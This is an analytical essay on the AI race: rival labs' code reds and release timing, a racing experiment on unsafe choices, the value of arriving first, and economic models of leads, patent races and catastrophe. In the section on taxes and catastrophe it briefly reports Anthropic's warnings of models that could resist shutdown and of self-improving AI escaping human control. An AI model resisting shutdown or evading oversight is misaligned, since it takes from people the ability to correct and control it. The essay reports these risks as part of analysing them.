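When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot built on LaMDA, a language model it had announced in 2021, but had not offered the chatbot to the general public. One reason to wait was that a chatbot could cut into Google's advertising business, as Android Authority noted. Grant and Metz, who reported Google's code red for The New York Times, quoted the worry that people who get a perfect answer won't click on any ads. This is another example of Arrow's replacement effect. After ChatGPT came out, Google risked losing advertising income whether or not it released a chatbot.

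According to a memo and an audio recording that Grant and Metz obtained, Sundar Pichai redirected many of Google's teams that December. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with misuse of its products) and other departments to develop and release AI products until a conference in May. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) pointed out that Google's executives still sounded cautious in public about new AI features.

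Tabahriti reports in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Google also turned to its founders, who had left their daily roles in 2019. They approved plans to add more chatbot features to search, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. Google unveiled its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared. The Decoder reported that Google planned more than 20 AI products that year and wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with over a billion users.

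Google could move that fast because it already had LaMDA, so the threat from OpenAI affected the timing of its chatbot's release much more than the timing of its development. The threat also changed what many employees worked on, but adding AI features to YouTube does not necessarily make models more capable.

The transfer of Trust and Safety staff is weak evidence that Google became less careful. It may have left fewer people to check existing products, or it may have put safety specialists closer to the new ones.

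### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, Google alarmed OpenAI, a reversal that Goldman (2025) noted at the time. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user.

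To free up people for this, Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat*. Several of these projects were supposed to bring in money, and Fortune (2025) describes them as part of OpenAI's plan to break even by 2030.

OpenAI therefore gave up short-term income because it was afraid of falling behind, though it may still have cared about returns. Keegan points out in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* that OpenAI had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion and needed a popular ChatGPT to pay for them. A company with such large commitments loses more by falling behind, so in the Tullock contest it is willing to spend more.

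Keegan also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on AGI and on the video app Sora 2. It is unclear how much research stopped, or for how long. But if teams followed the instruction, competition for today's customers took effort away from the long-term goal the companies are supposedly racing towards.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025), The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the launch up from later in the month to 9 December because of Gemini 3. If so, customers got the model at most 20 days sooner than OpenAI had planned. 9to5Mac noted that GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had followed GPT-5 by three months.

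Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red was why the model came out the week it did. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes her saying that OpenAI had been building it "for many months". Customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably finished it before the code red. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) adds that the company develops several models at once.

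OpenAI's executives had an obvious reason to deny rushing GPT-5.2, but other evidence suggests that they did not rush the research. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, notes that the model's knowledge ended in August 2025, while that of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 ended in September 2024, so it was evidently more than a quick adjustment to its predecessor. On OpenAI's own test of professional work, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI could hardly have made that improvement in the ten days after Altman's memo.

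Some employees asked for more time before the release, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. That suggests some haste, but people can want more time for many reasons, and Simo maintained that OpenAI had followed its safety procedures. OpenAI had rearranged its work to avoid losing ground to Gemini 3. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

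### The releases of 2026

A developer under pressure from a rival sometimes limits the release of its next model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, only to selected partners. In June its Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic had not led this index since June 2024.

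OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 that month. According to The Information, Altman told staff that the model would go to a small group of partners first, at the federal government's request, and that the government would approve each customer during the preview. Altman still wanted a wide release as soon as possible, and he presented the limited preview as the best way to get there. Even so, OpenAI accepted a delay for most customers when a competitor had just taken the lead or was about to.

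Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models again in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers now release models so often that many launches will fall close together by chance. A company that launches a model every six weeks, whatever its rivals do, has a one-in-three chance of launching within two weeks after any given rival launch. Showing that one company hurried because of another therefore requires more than close dates. It requires evidence of a changed plan, such as The Verge's report about GPT-5.2.

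### Seventeen changes of lead

Leads have become much shorter since GPT-4, which topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

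In roughly half of these changes in the leading model, OpenAI overtook its own earlier model, so the leading company changed about once every three months on average. Some of the leads were also tiny, and given the range of uncertainty Epoch AI reports for each score, a one-point advantage like Fable 5's may not be a real difference.

Frequent changes of lead don't necessarily mean fast progress. If the best score rises by 12 points in a year, the pace is the same whether one model adds all 12 points or two companies take turns adding two at a time, which would produce six new leaders. The Decoder describes the recent jumps as smaller but more frequent than those in GPT-4's time, so the lead may be changing more often partly because companies are releasing their improvements in smaller pieces. But the leading developers are close to level on the index, which is when the escape-competition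 effect is strongest.

### An experiment with pairs of players

Real cases of companies reacting to a rival have no control group. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on similar choices under fixed rules. The researchers recruited people online and paired them, and 340 completed it. Each player ran an imaginary company racing against the other player's.

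In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players never knew when the race would end.

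The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

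The table gives a player's expected earnings, calculated from these rules for a race of nine rounds, the average length. The last column shows how often people made unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a safe rival | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
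| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always make the unsafe choice do much worse than two who always make the safe one. But if a player's rival always makes the safe choice, a single unsafe choice turns a tie into a win. That raises the player's expected earnings by about two-thirds even when the maximum risk is 90%, which may explain why people took so many risks in every group.

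Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups. The 10% group, which they added later, chose unsafe development slightly more often. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

Players copied each other, and this was the clearest pattern. After a rival chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would then choose it 65–70% of the time.

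Fernández Domingos and Han also report that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. A simpler analysis, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, gives a small estimate in the opposite direction. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because unsafe choices put players ahead. Both the finding about players who were behind and the one about copying came from exploring the data after the planned comparisons had found nothing.

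The maximum bonus was only £5, and the players were ordinary people, not executives who answer to boards and regulators. Every player had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't measure how much risk people would have taken without a competitor or for a smaller prize.

The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the harm that one developer's risk-taking can do to others. The rules also gave players who were behind an extra reason to take risks, because the risk counted only if they caught up. In the real race, a lab that is behind could cause a serious accident without ever catching up.

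*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with seven language models instead of people, in races of two to five players. The models differed in how they reacted to being ahead or behind, and adding more competitors had no consistent effect. A model could remember the rules well and still lose track of the race, and doing the arithmetic for it could change its choices. The models' behaviour may therefore reflect confusion as much as strategy, and it gives little support to a general rule that falling behind leads to recklessness.

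### Release dates, caution and pace

A lab under pressure from a rival can release models sooner, and perhaps test them less, without developing them any faster. Suppose a lab finishes a model every three months and normally waits four weeks before releasing it. If it cuts the wait to two weeks, customers get each model two weeks sooner, but they still get a new one every three months. If the lab had been using those two weeks for safety tests, each model now gets less testing.

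There is good evidence that rivals affected Google's release dates in 2023, and fairly good evidence that they affected OpenAI's in 2025. The evidence that rivals affect how cautious labs are is weaker. The experiment suggests that a lab may take more risks because it sees a competitor doing so, even if the lab is not behind. If real labs behave this way, one careless release could lead others to lower their standards, and visible restraint by a leading lab could have the opposite effect.

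Neither Google's code red nor OpenAI's is good evidence that research sped up. Both companies relied on models they already had, and OpenAI reportedly paused some of its most ambitious work. An early release could still speed up other developers by letting them start learning from the new model sooner.

Constant competition could also affect research long before a company declares a code red. OpenAI could respond to Gemini 3 within weeks because it already had several models in development. It presumably had that many partly because it expected its rivals to keep improving. If competition speeds up research in this way, most of the effect would come before a code red and would not show up in a company's response to one.

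## How much is arriving first worth?

A lab's reason to hurry depends largely on what it would gain by building superintelligence first. According to abundanist, many lab leaders and investors privately expect the winner to collect close to the world's entire white-collar wage bill, about $30 trillion a year. SpaceX gave a similar figure when it filed to sell shares. It estimated the total market open to it at $28.5 trillion a year, about 80% of it for business applications. The world spends only $5–6 trillion on computing and software, so abundanist concludes that SpaceX is counting on spending on AI to replace spending on wages.

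Those figures cover what customers might pay all suppliers combined, so arriving first would be worth only part of that total. That part could be enormous if an early lead grows by itself, or close to nothing if rivals catch up within weeks.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI can help build better AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's amended prospectus. The average engineer there contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

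Research has not become 45 times faster, though. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and engineers spend 50 of them writing code. If AI makes the coding 45 times faster, those 50 days shrink to about one, but the project still takes about 51 days. The rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them, takes as long as before. Some of the extra code may also be of little use.

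Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach what its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It also warned that its measurements lag, so it may recognize an acceleration only after it has happened.

A faster pace can make a short lead more valuable. Suppose AI makes research four times faster once it passes some threshold, and the second lab reaches that threshold four months after the first. In those four months, the leader does research that would have taken 16 months at the old pace. The second lab then speeds up too and remains four months behind, but the gap between the two labs' models is four times as large as before. If the second lab had been only two weeks behind, the gap would be about two months of research at the old pace. The gap keeps growing only if each improvement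 speeds up research further, so that the leader always moves faster than its follower.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors. He reports that the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This is his paraphrase, and companies tend to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus. If he is right, Anthropic worries at least as much about what it would lose by coming second as about what it would gain by coming first.

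Anthropic also told investors that it does not expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that the company admits its safety measures could slow it down compared with less cautious competitors. If oversight takes time, whichever lab supervises its AI least may gain a lead from automated research.

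### Revenue, computing power and secrecy

A leading lab can also spend its higher revenue on more computers, which help it stay ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029.

Part of that money strengthens a competitor. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or $37 billion a year. Labs that are behind can also raise money from investors, as Meta planned to do in October, so a lab with less revenue doesn't necessarily have fewer computers.

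Economies of scale could still concentrate the market. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition between developers at the time, but also costs that favour large companies. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a lab with 100 million customers must recover $100 from each, while a lab with 10 million must recover $1,000. Korinek and Vipra worry that a few companies could come to dominate the market, and that those owning several stages of production, such as computers, models and applications, could shut out competitors.

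The argument from economies of scale favours the largest lab, which may not be the first. A company as rich as Google could arrive several months late and still end up with the most customers. Economies of scale help the first lab only if it can sign up customers before larger rivals catch up, and if those customers stay.

A lab could protect its lead by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Rivals cannot distil a model whose answers they never see, and they may not know how far behind they are. But secrecy is expensive. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic held back every new model for six months while competitors kept releasing theirs, it would put most of that revenue at risk. A lab would lose less revenue by selling a weaker version and keeping the strongest one in-house.

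### RAND's model of a permanent lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when an early lead in AGI would become permanent. He models two economies, a leader and a follower, which could be countries or groups of countries. AI in the model can do any work people do. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if it keeps widening by itself and nothing the follower has the resources to do will restore the balance.

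The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in AI quality (*x*), how widely they use AI (*z*) and computing hardware (*h*). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the two are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. When investment adjusts quickly and capital costs the same in both economies, the income gap is *x* + *z*. A leader whose AI is twice as good and twice as widely used then has four times the follower's income.

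The leader starts with a temporary advantage. After it ends, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows (with simpler letters than Sytsma's for some of the rates):

change in *x* = *ax* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* + *bz*

The rate *a* is the effect of a quality gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh the copying. At −0.2, the gap would halve about every three and a half years if nothing else affected it. The rate *b* is the equivalent for the gap in AI use, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. The rate *β* is the effect of the gap in use on the gap in quality, because the leader learns how to improve its AI when it is widely used. The rate *ρ* is the effect of quality on use, because better AI is easier to put to use.

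The lead grows without limit if *a* + *b* is above zero, or if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. So it can grow even when the follower copies well, if use and improvement reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI it has enough computers to run, so its lead depends on how fast it can build more computers. Let *μ* be the rate at which higher income pays for hardware, and let *c*, which is again negative, be the rate at which a hardware gap changes by itself. The main condition for a growing lead becomes *βμ* > *a*(*c* + *μ*).

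Sytsma describes several scenarios, and putting his numbers into the two conditions gives these results:

| Scenario | *βρ* and *ab* | With plentiful hardware | *βμ* and *a*(*c* + *μ*) | With scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress hits a wall | 0.005 and 0.0625 | Lead shrinks | 0.0005 and 0.06 | Lead shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 and 0.0225 | Lead grows | 0.01 and 0.015 | Lead shrinks |
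| Use and improvement reinforce each other | 0.81 and 0.04 | Lead grows | 0.09 and 0.02 | Lead grows |
| AI speeds up its own research | 0.01 and −0.01 | Lead grows | 0.015 and 0.005 | Lead grows |

In the stable-gap scenario, whether the lead grows or fades depends on whether chips are scarce. Where use and improvement strongly reinforce each other, the lead grows even though AI does not speed up its own research and the follower copies quickly.

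### What the simulations depend on

Sytsma does not know the true rates, so he simulated the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between three months and two years. The table gives the outcomes after 20 years when investment adjusts quickly.

| Head start | Lead dies away | Lead grows, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap of 100-fold or more |
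|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

Making the head start eight times as long raises the share of extreme outcomes by only about a third and barely changes the chance that the lead fades. In this model, the outcome depends more on whether the lead reinforces itself than on its length, so a few months can be enough, while even a two-year lead fades without that reinforcement. There is little between these two outcomes, and where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

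The high share of extreme outcomes comes mostly from the assumed range of *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, meaning that a better AI widened its own lead. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that ended in a 100-fold gap. Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive *a* ended in such a gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Whether arriving first is worth a fortune therefore depends mainly on whether *a* will be positive, which the simulations cannot establish.

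Sytsma's upper limit for *a* is largely guesswork. He starts from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after rivals copy its work. The result is 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the same calculation would give about 0.1.

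Sytsma also tests whether a rival could still stop the leader after the leader has become five times richer. His toughest package of measures, which includes controls on advanced chips, prevents a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases when *a* is negative but only 12% when it is positive. He warns against reading any of this as a forecast. In his equations, gaps can grow forever, but he notes that the gap might become very large and then stop growing if followers tried harder as they fell further behind.

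The model applies less well to companies than to countries. AI models are easier to copy than economies, and a lab can hire its rival's researchers or rent the same computers. A country also keeps most of what it produces, while a lab earns only what it can charge its customers. A lab might therefore give the American economy a permanent lead and still earn only ordinary profits.

So far there is little sign that being ahead helps a lab extend its lead. If *a* were already strongly positive for labs, one of them should have been pulling steadily ahead, but the leading company on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed about once every three months since early 2024. Leads could start to reinforce themselves once AI does more of the research.

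### Three reasons to doubt the windfall

Critics of the race often combine three claims: that the technology is worth less than its promoters think, that the winner will keep little of its value, and that the lead will be short. A less valuable technology would shrink the market for every lab, but how much better the first lab does than the second depends on the share of the value the winner keeps and the length of its lead.

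abundanist makes all three claims. For the value of the technology, he cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He also cites a 2026 survey in which economists, forecasters and AI companies' own staff typically expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year until 2030. If AI surpassed people at most work by then, the AI experts' median forecast was 5.3% a year for 2025–2050. abundanist dismisses even this as less than double the normal rate, but it is three times the official baseline of 1.7% that he quotes. The survey makes a tenfold increase in the economy within ten years look very unlikely, but it still leaves room for a lot of extra income.

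### How quickly rivals catch up

Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and several closed labs are closer than that. If capability keeps growing gradually, three or four companies could reach superintelligence within weeks of each other, and it might be hard to agree on which was first.

Customers already switch to imitations for much of their work, but so far spend less on them. Vercel, a platform for software developers, sends requests to many companies' models. TechCentral.ie reports that open models processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers evidently pay much more for models they consider better. Vercel is only one platform, and Anthropic's share there reflects its popularity with programmers as well as any technical lead.

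Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Being ahead pays well, but Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, which also suggests that leads are short and that a lab has to keep renewing them.

Imitation reduces the value of arriving first by less if AI takes over research. If the leader can do 16 months' worth of research in the four months a rival needs to copy today's best model, the copy will be outdated by the time it is finished. Past catch-up times are therefore a good guide to how soon rivals will match the next model, but not to how soon they would match superintelligence.

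### How much the winner would keep

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. The innovators' overall share was this low because, by his estimate, they captured only about 7% at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year.

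Nordhaus's estimate is an average for the whole economy, including small improvements that anyone could copy, and some inventors kept far more. If AI did work worth $30 trillion a year, even 2% of that would be $600 billion, almost nine times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. But all the developers would share that sum, and only part of it would be a reward for arriving first.

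abundanist expects the companies that use AI to benefit before their customers do. He co-wrote a study of 51 successful business deployments, in which AI agents that asked people for help only with difficult cases raised productivity by 71% (the median). Where a person had to approve the AI's work, the gain was 30%. The study attributes the differences in results to how companies organized the work, which suggests that a better model is only part of what makes AI valuable to a business. It can't settle how much labs will earn, because a company might save money and still pay a high price for the model. The study also covers only successes.

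His other example is Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the early internet. It became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, at about $555 billion, then lost over 85% of its market value within two years. Its shares did not return to their peak until December 2025, although its revenue kept growing. Cisco shows that investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much for the company that supplies it. The example is weaker evidence that leading suppliers earn little, because Cisco stayed in business and its profits recovered.

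### Taxes, state control and catastrophe

Governments may tax away some of the gains from arriving first. Anthropic lists AI-specific taxes among its risks, according to Hindustan Times. abundanist proposes a charge on AI use, higher taxes on data centres and a levy on companies that replace many workers. He relies on *The AI Layoff Trap*, a model by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which people who lose their jobs spend less at every company. With ten companies, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost through its own automation, so all ten automate more than is good for them as a group. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can correct this.

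The effect on the race depends on the kind of tax. Suppose again that the leading lab earns $80 billion a year and the others earn $50 billion each, so the prize for arriving first is $30 billion a year. A 20% tax on all profits leaves the leader with $64 billion and the others with $40 billion each, which reduces the prize to $24 billion. A 50% tax on profits above $50 billion doesn't affect the others and reduces the prize to $15 billion. The second tax takes slightly less from the leader than the first, $15 billion instead of $16 billion, but it reduces the prize by $15 billion instead of $6 billion.

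A government could also decide which lab benefits. In February 2026, according to abundanist, the American government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved defence work to OpenAI. A state that considered superintelligence vital to its security might take full control of it. But it could also protect the first developer and buy everything that developer makes, which might make arriving first worth more.

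The winner could also lose everything in a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors of "existential risks to humanity" and of models that could resist being shut down. AI that builds its own successors could make a lead permanent, but it could also pass flaws from one model to the next, and those flaws could be hard to find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI.

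### An expected-value calculation

A simple calculation combines these arguments:

expected prize = yearly value × extra share kept × years ahead × chance of winning × chance of survival

The extra share is the share the first lab keeps minus the share it would have kept by coming second. Both sets of inputs below are illustrations, and they use the same yearly value so that differences in the results come only from the other factors.

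| | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of the technology | $30,000 billion | $30,000 billion |
| Extra share kept by the first lab | 2% | 10% |
| Length of the lead | 6 months | 10 years |
| Chance of winning | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of survival | 80% | 95% |
| Expected prize | $48 billion | $11,400 billion |

The cautious figure is less than a quarter of what Alphabet planned to invest in 2026, although much of that investment also serves existing customers. The optimistic figure is more than 200 times the cautious one, and the length of the lead accounts for most of the difference. Lengthening the lead from six months to ten years raises the cautious figure from $48 billion to $960 billion, while halving the value of the technology would only halve either figure.

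Someone can therefore doubt the windfall and still put a high value on arriving first. A lab leader who thinks the cautious inputs are 90% likely and the optimistic ones 10% likely should value the prize at about $1,180 billion, nearly all of it from the optimistic case. Evidence that leads have been short so far will not change that estimate much unless it also makes a self-reinforcing lead less likely.

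The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but they probably aren't. A ten-year lead is most plausible if AI rapidly improves itself, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. If the chance of survival in the optimistic case is 50% instead of 95%, the expected prize in that case falls to $6,000 billion, and the lab leader's overall estimate falls to about $640 billion, still more than 13 times the cautious figure.

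Some labs also want more than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a share that pays them nothing. If the founders believe that a rival would handle superintelligence carelessly, they may want to arrive first even if the lead earns no extra profit.

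The danger of catastrophe may also deter a single lab less than the calculation implies. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% if a lab races and only 82% if it quits, because its rivals would carry on. By quitting, the lab would give up any chance of the prize and reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 20% to 18%.

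## What models predict when rivals multiply or the prize shrinks

New rivals and a smaller prize both reduce what a lab can expect to earn, but they can have opposite effects on the pace of development. Economists have modelled races for a single invention since the 1970s, and two classic models differ in their predictions of how each firm reacts to more competitors.

### Two patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, describes identical firms racing for one invention. Each firm pays for all its research at the start, which gives it a fixed chance of success each year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. In this model, each firm invests less as more rivals enter.

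*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes the cost assumption so that each firm pays an entry cost and then keeps paying for research until one of them makes the discovery. With this change, each firm spends more per year as rivals enter, the opposite of Loury's result. In both models, the invention arrives sooner when more firms compete.

The table applies both models to a prize of $1 trillion. It leaves out interest and entry costs, assumes that working twice as fast costs four times as much, and sets costs so that two labs need four years on average.

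| How labs pay | Labs | Each lab spends | Average wait | Each lab expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | $125 billion | 4 years | $375 billion |
| At the start | 5 | $80 billion | 2 years | $120 billion |
| Every year | 2 | $42 billion a year | 4 years | $333 billion |
| Every year | 5 | $74 billion a year | 1.2 years | $111 billion |

When labs pay at the start, an extra dollar costs a dollar however long the race lasts, and it is less likely to decide the winner when there are more rivals. Without interest, Loury's model works like a Tullock contest in which extra money helps only a little. When labs pay every year, adding $1 billion to the yearly budget costs $4 billion in a four-year race but only $1.2 billion in a 1.2-year race. Races with more labs are shorter, so each lab can afford a larger yearly budget. Over the whole race, each lab spends about $89 billion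 on average when there are five labs, roughly half as much as when there are two.

AI developers have both kinds of cost. Anthropic's binding contracts for computing resemble Loury's up-front cost, while salaries and short-term rentals are closer to Lee and Wilde's yearly cost. But Lee and Wilde's result also depends on the losers stopping their spending once somebody wins, and labs would probably not close their research programmes as soon as a rival announced superintelligence.

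A smaller prize slows the race in both models. If the prize falls to $500 billion, the average wait with five labs rises from 2 years to 2.8 when they pay at the start, and from 1.2 years to 2.4 when they pay every year. Five labs competing for this smaller prize are still faster than two competing for the full one. The prize would have to fall by 75% when labs pay at the start, or 70% when they pay every year, before five labs were as slow as those two. Low expected profits are therefore a poor guide to the pace of development unless we know what caused them.

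Both models also keep the prize the same size however many firms compete for it. That makes sense when the inventor gets an exclusive right, such as a strong patent. Gilbert says in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) that when rivals can independently make and use the same discovery, each additional rival usually reduces the value of inventing, and competition can then reduce research. A patent probably wouldn't stop Google from building superintelligence a few months after OpenAI, so new labs are likely to shrink the prize as well as compete for it. Gilbert concludes that economists have plenty of models with clear predictions, but that it is hard to know which one fits a particular market.

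These models also make the simplifying assumption that past research doesn't count. A firm that has done research for five years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started today and spends the same amount, so no firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that when past research does count, a follower may give up even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. It keeps competing only if it can jump ahead. AI labs have overtaken one another often enough since 2024 to suggest that followers can jump ahead, which helps explain why so many are still racing.

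### Adding the danger of catastrophe

In the patent models, rushing costs money but the invention works equally well. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped the assumption that rushing doesn't affect quality in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model, in which each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety from zero to one. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

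Winning safely is worth 1, and a losing team gets 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, so *e* is the prize for coming first. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If *e* is 0.5, a loser gets half of what the winner gets.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the threat of being overtaken limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead. If it chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and will do so when *e* is 1. The leader therefore has to choose 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. When *e* is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. The runner-up could still win by choosing just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the safer leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, to it. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

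Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If the teams' capabilities are spread at random over a range equal to the capability a team gives up to be fully safe, the average chance of disaster under these rules is 67% with two teams and 83% with five when *e* is 1. When *e* is 0.5, the figures are 42% and 67%. Halving the prize therefore almost exactly offsets adding three teams. The model does not include time, so it represents a faster race only as neglected safety.

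*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also predicts that adding competitors shifts resources from safety to speed. In its model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, some of the extra resources also make AGI safer, but above a critical number of firms, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

Above that number, firms also race for something they expect to make them worse off. This can be rational if, for example, five labs compete for a $1,000 billion prize but there is a 40% chance that the race instead ends in a catastrophe that costs each of them $2,000 billion. Even the lab that arrives first loses $200 billion on average. A lab that races has a one-in-five chance of being first and expects to lose $680 billion. If it quits and the others carry on just as dangerously, it expects to lose $800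 billion. Quitting makes sense only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40% to below 34%.

Dziuda likewise argues, in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, similarly finds that the shared harm of a catastrophe does not affect the decision of either the United States or China, because each would suffer it either way.

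### The cost of one month's delay

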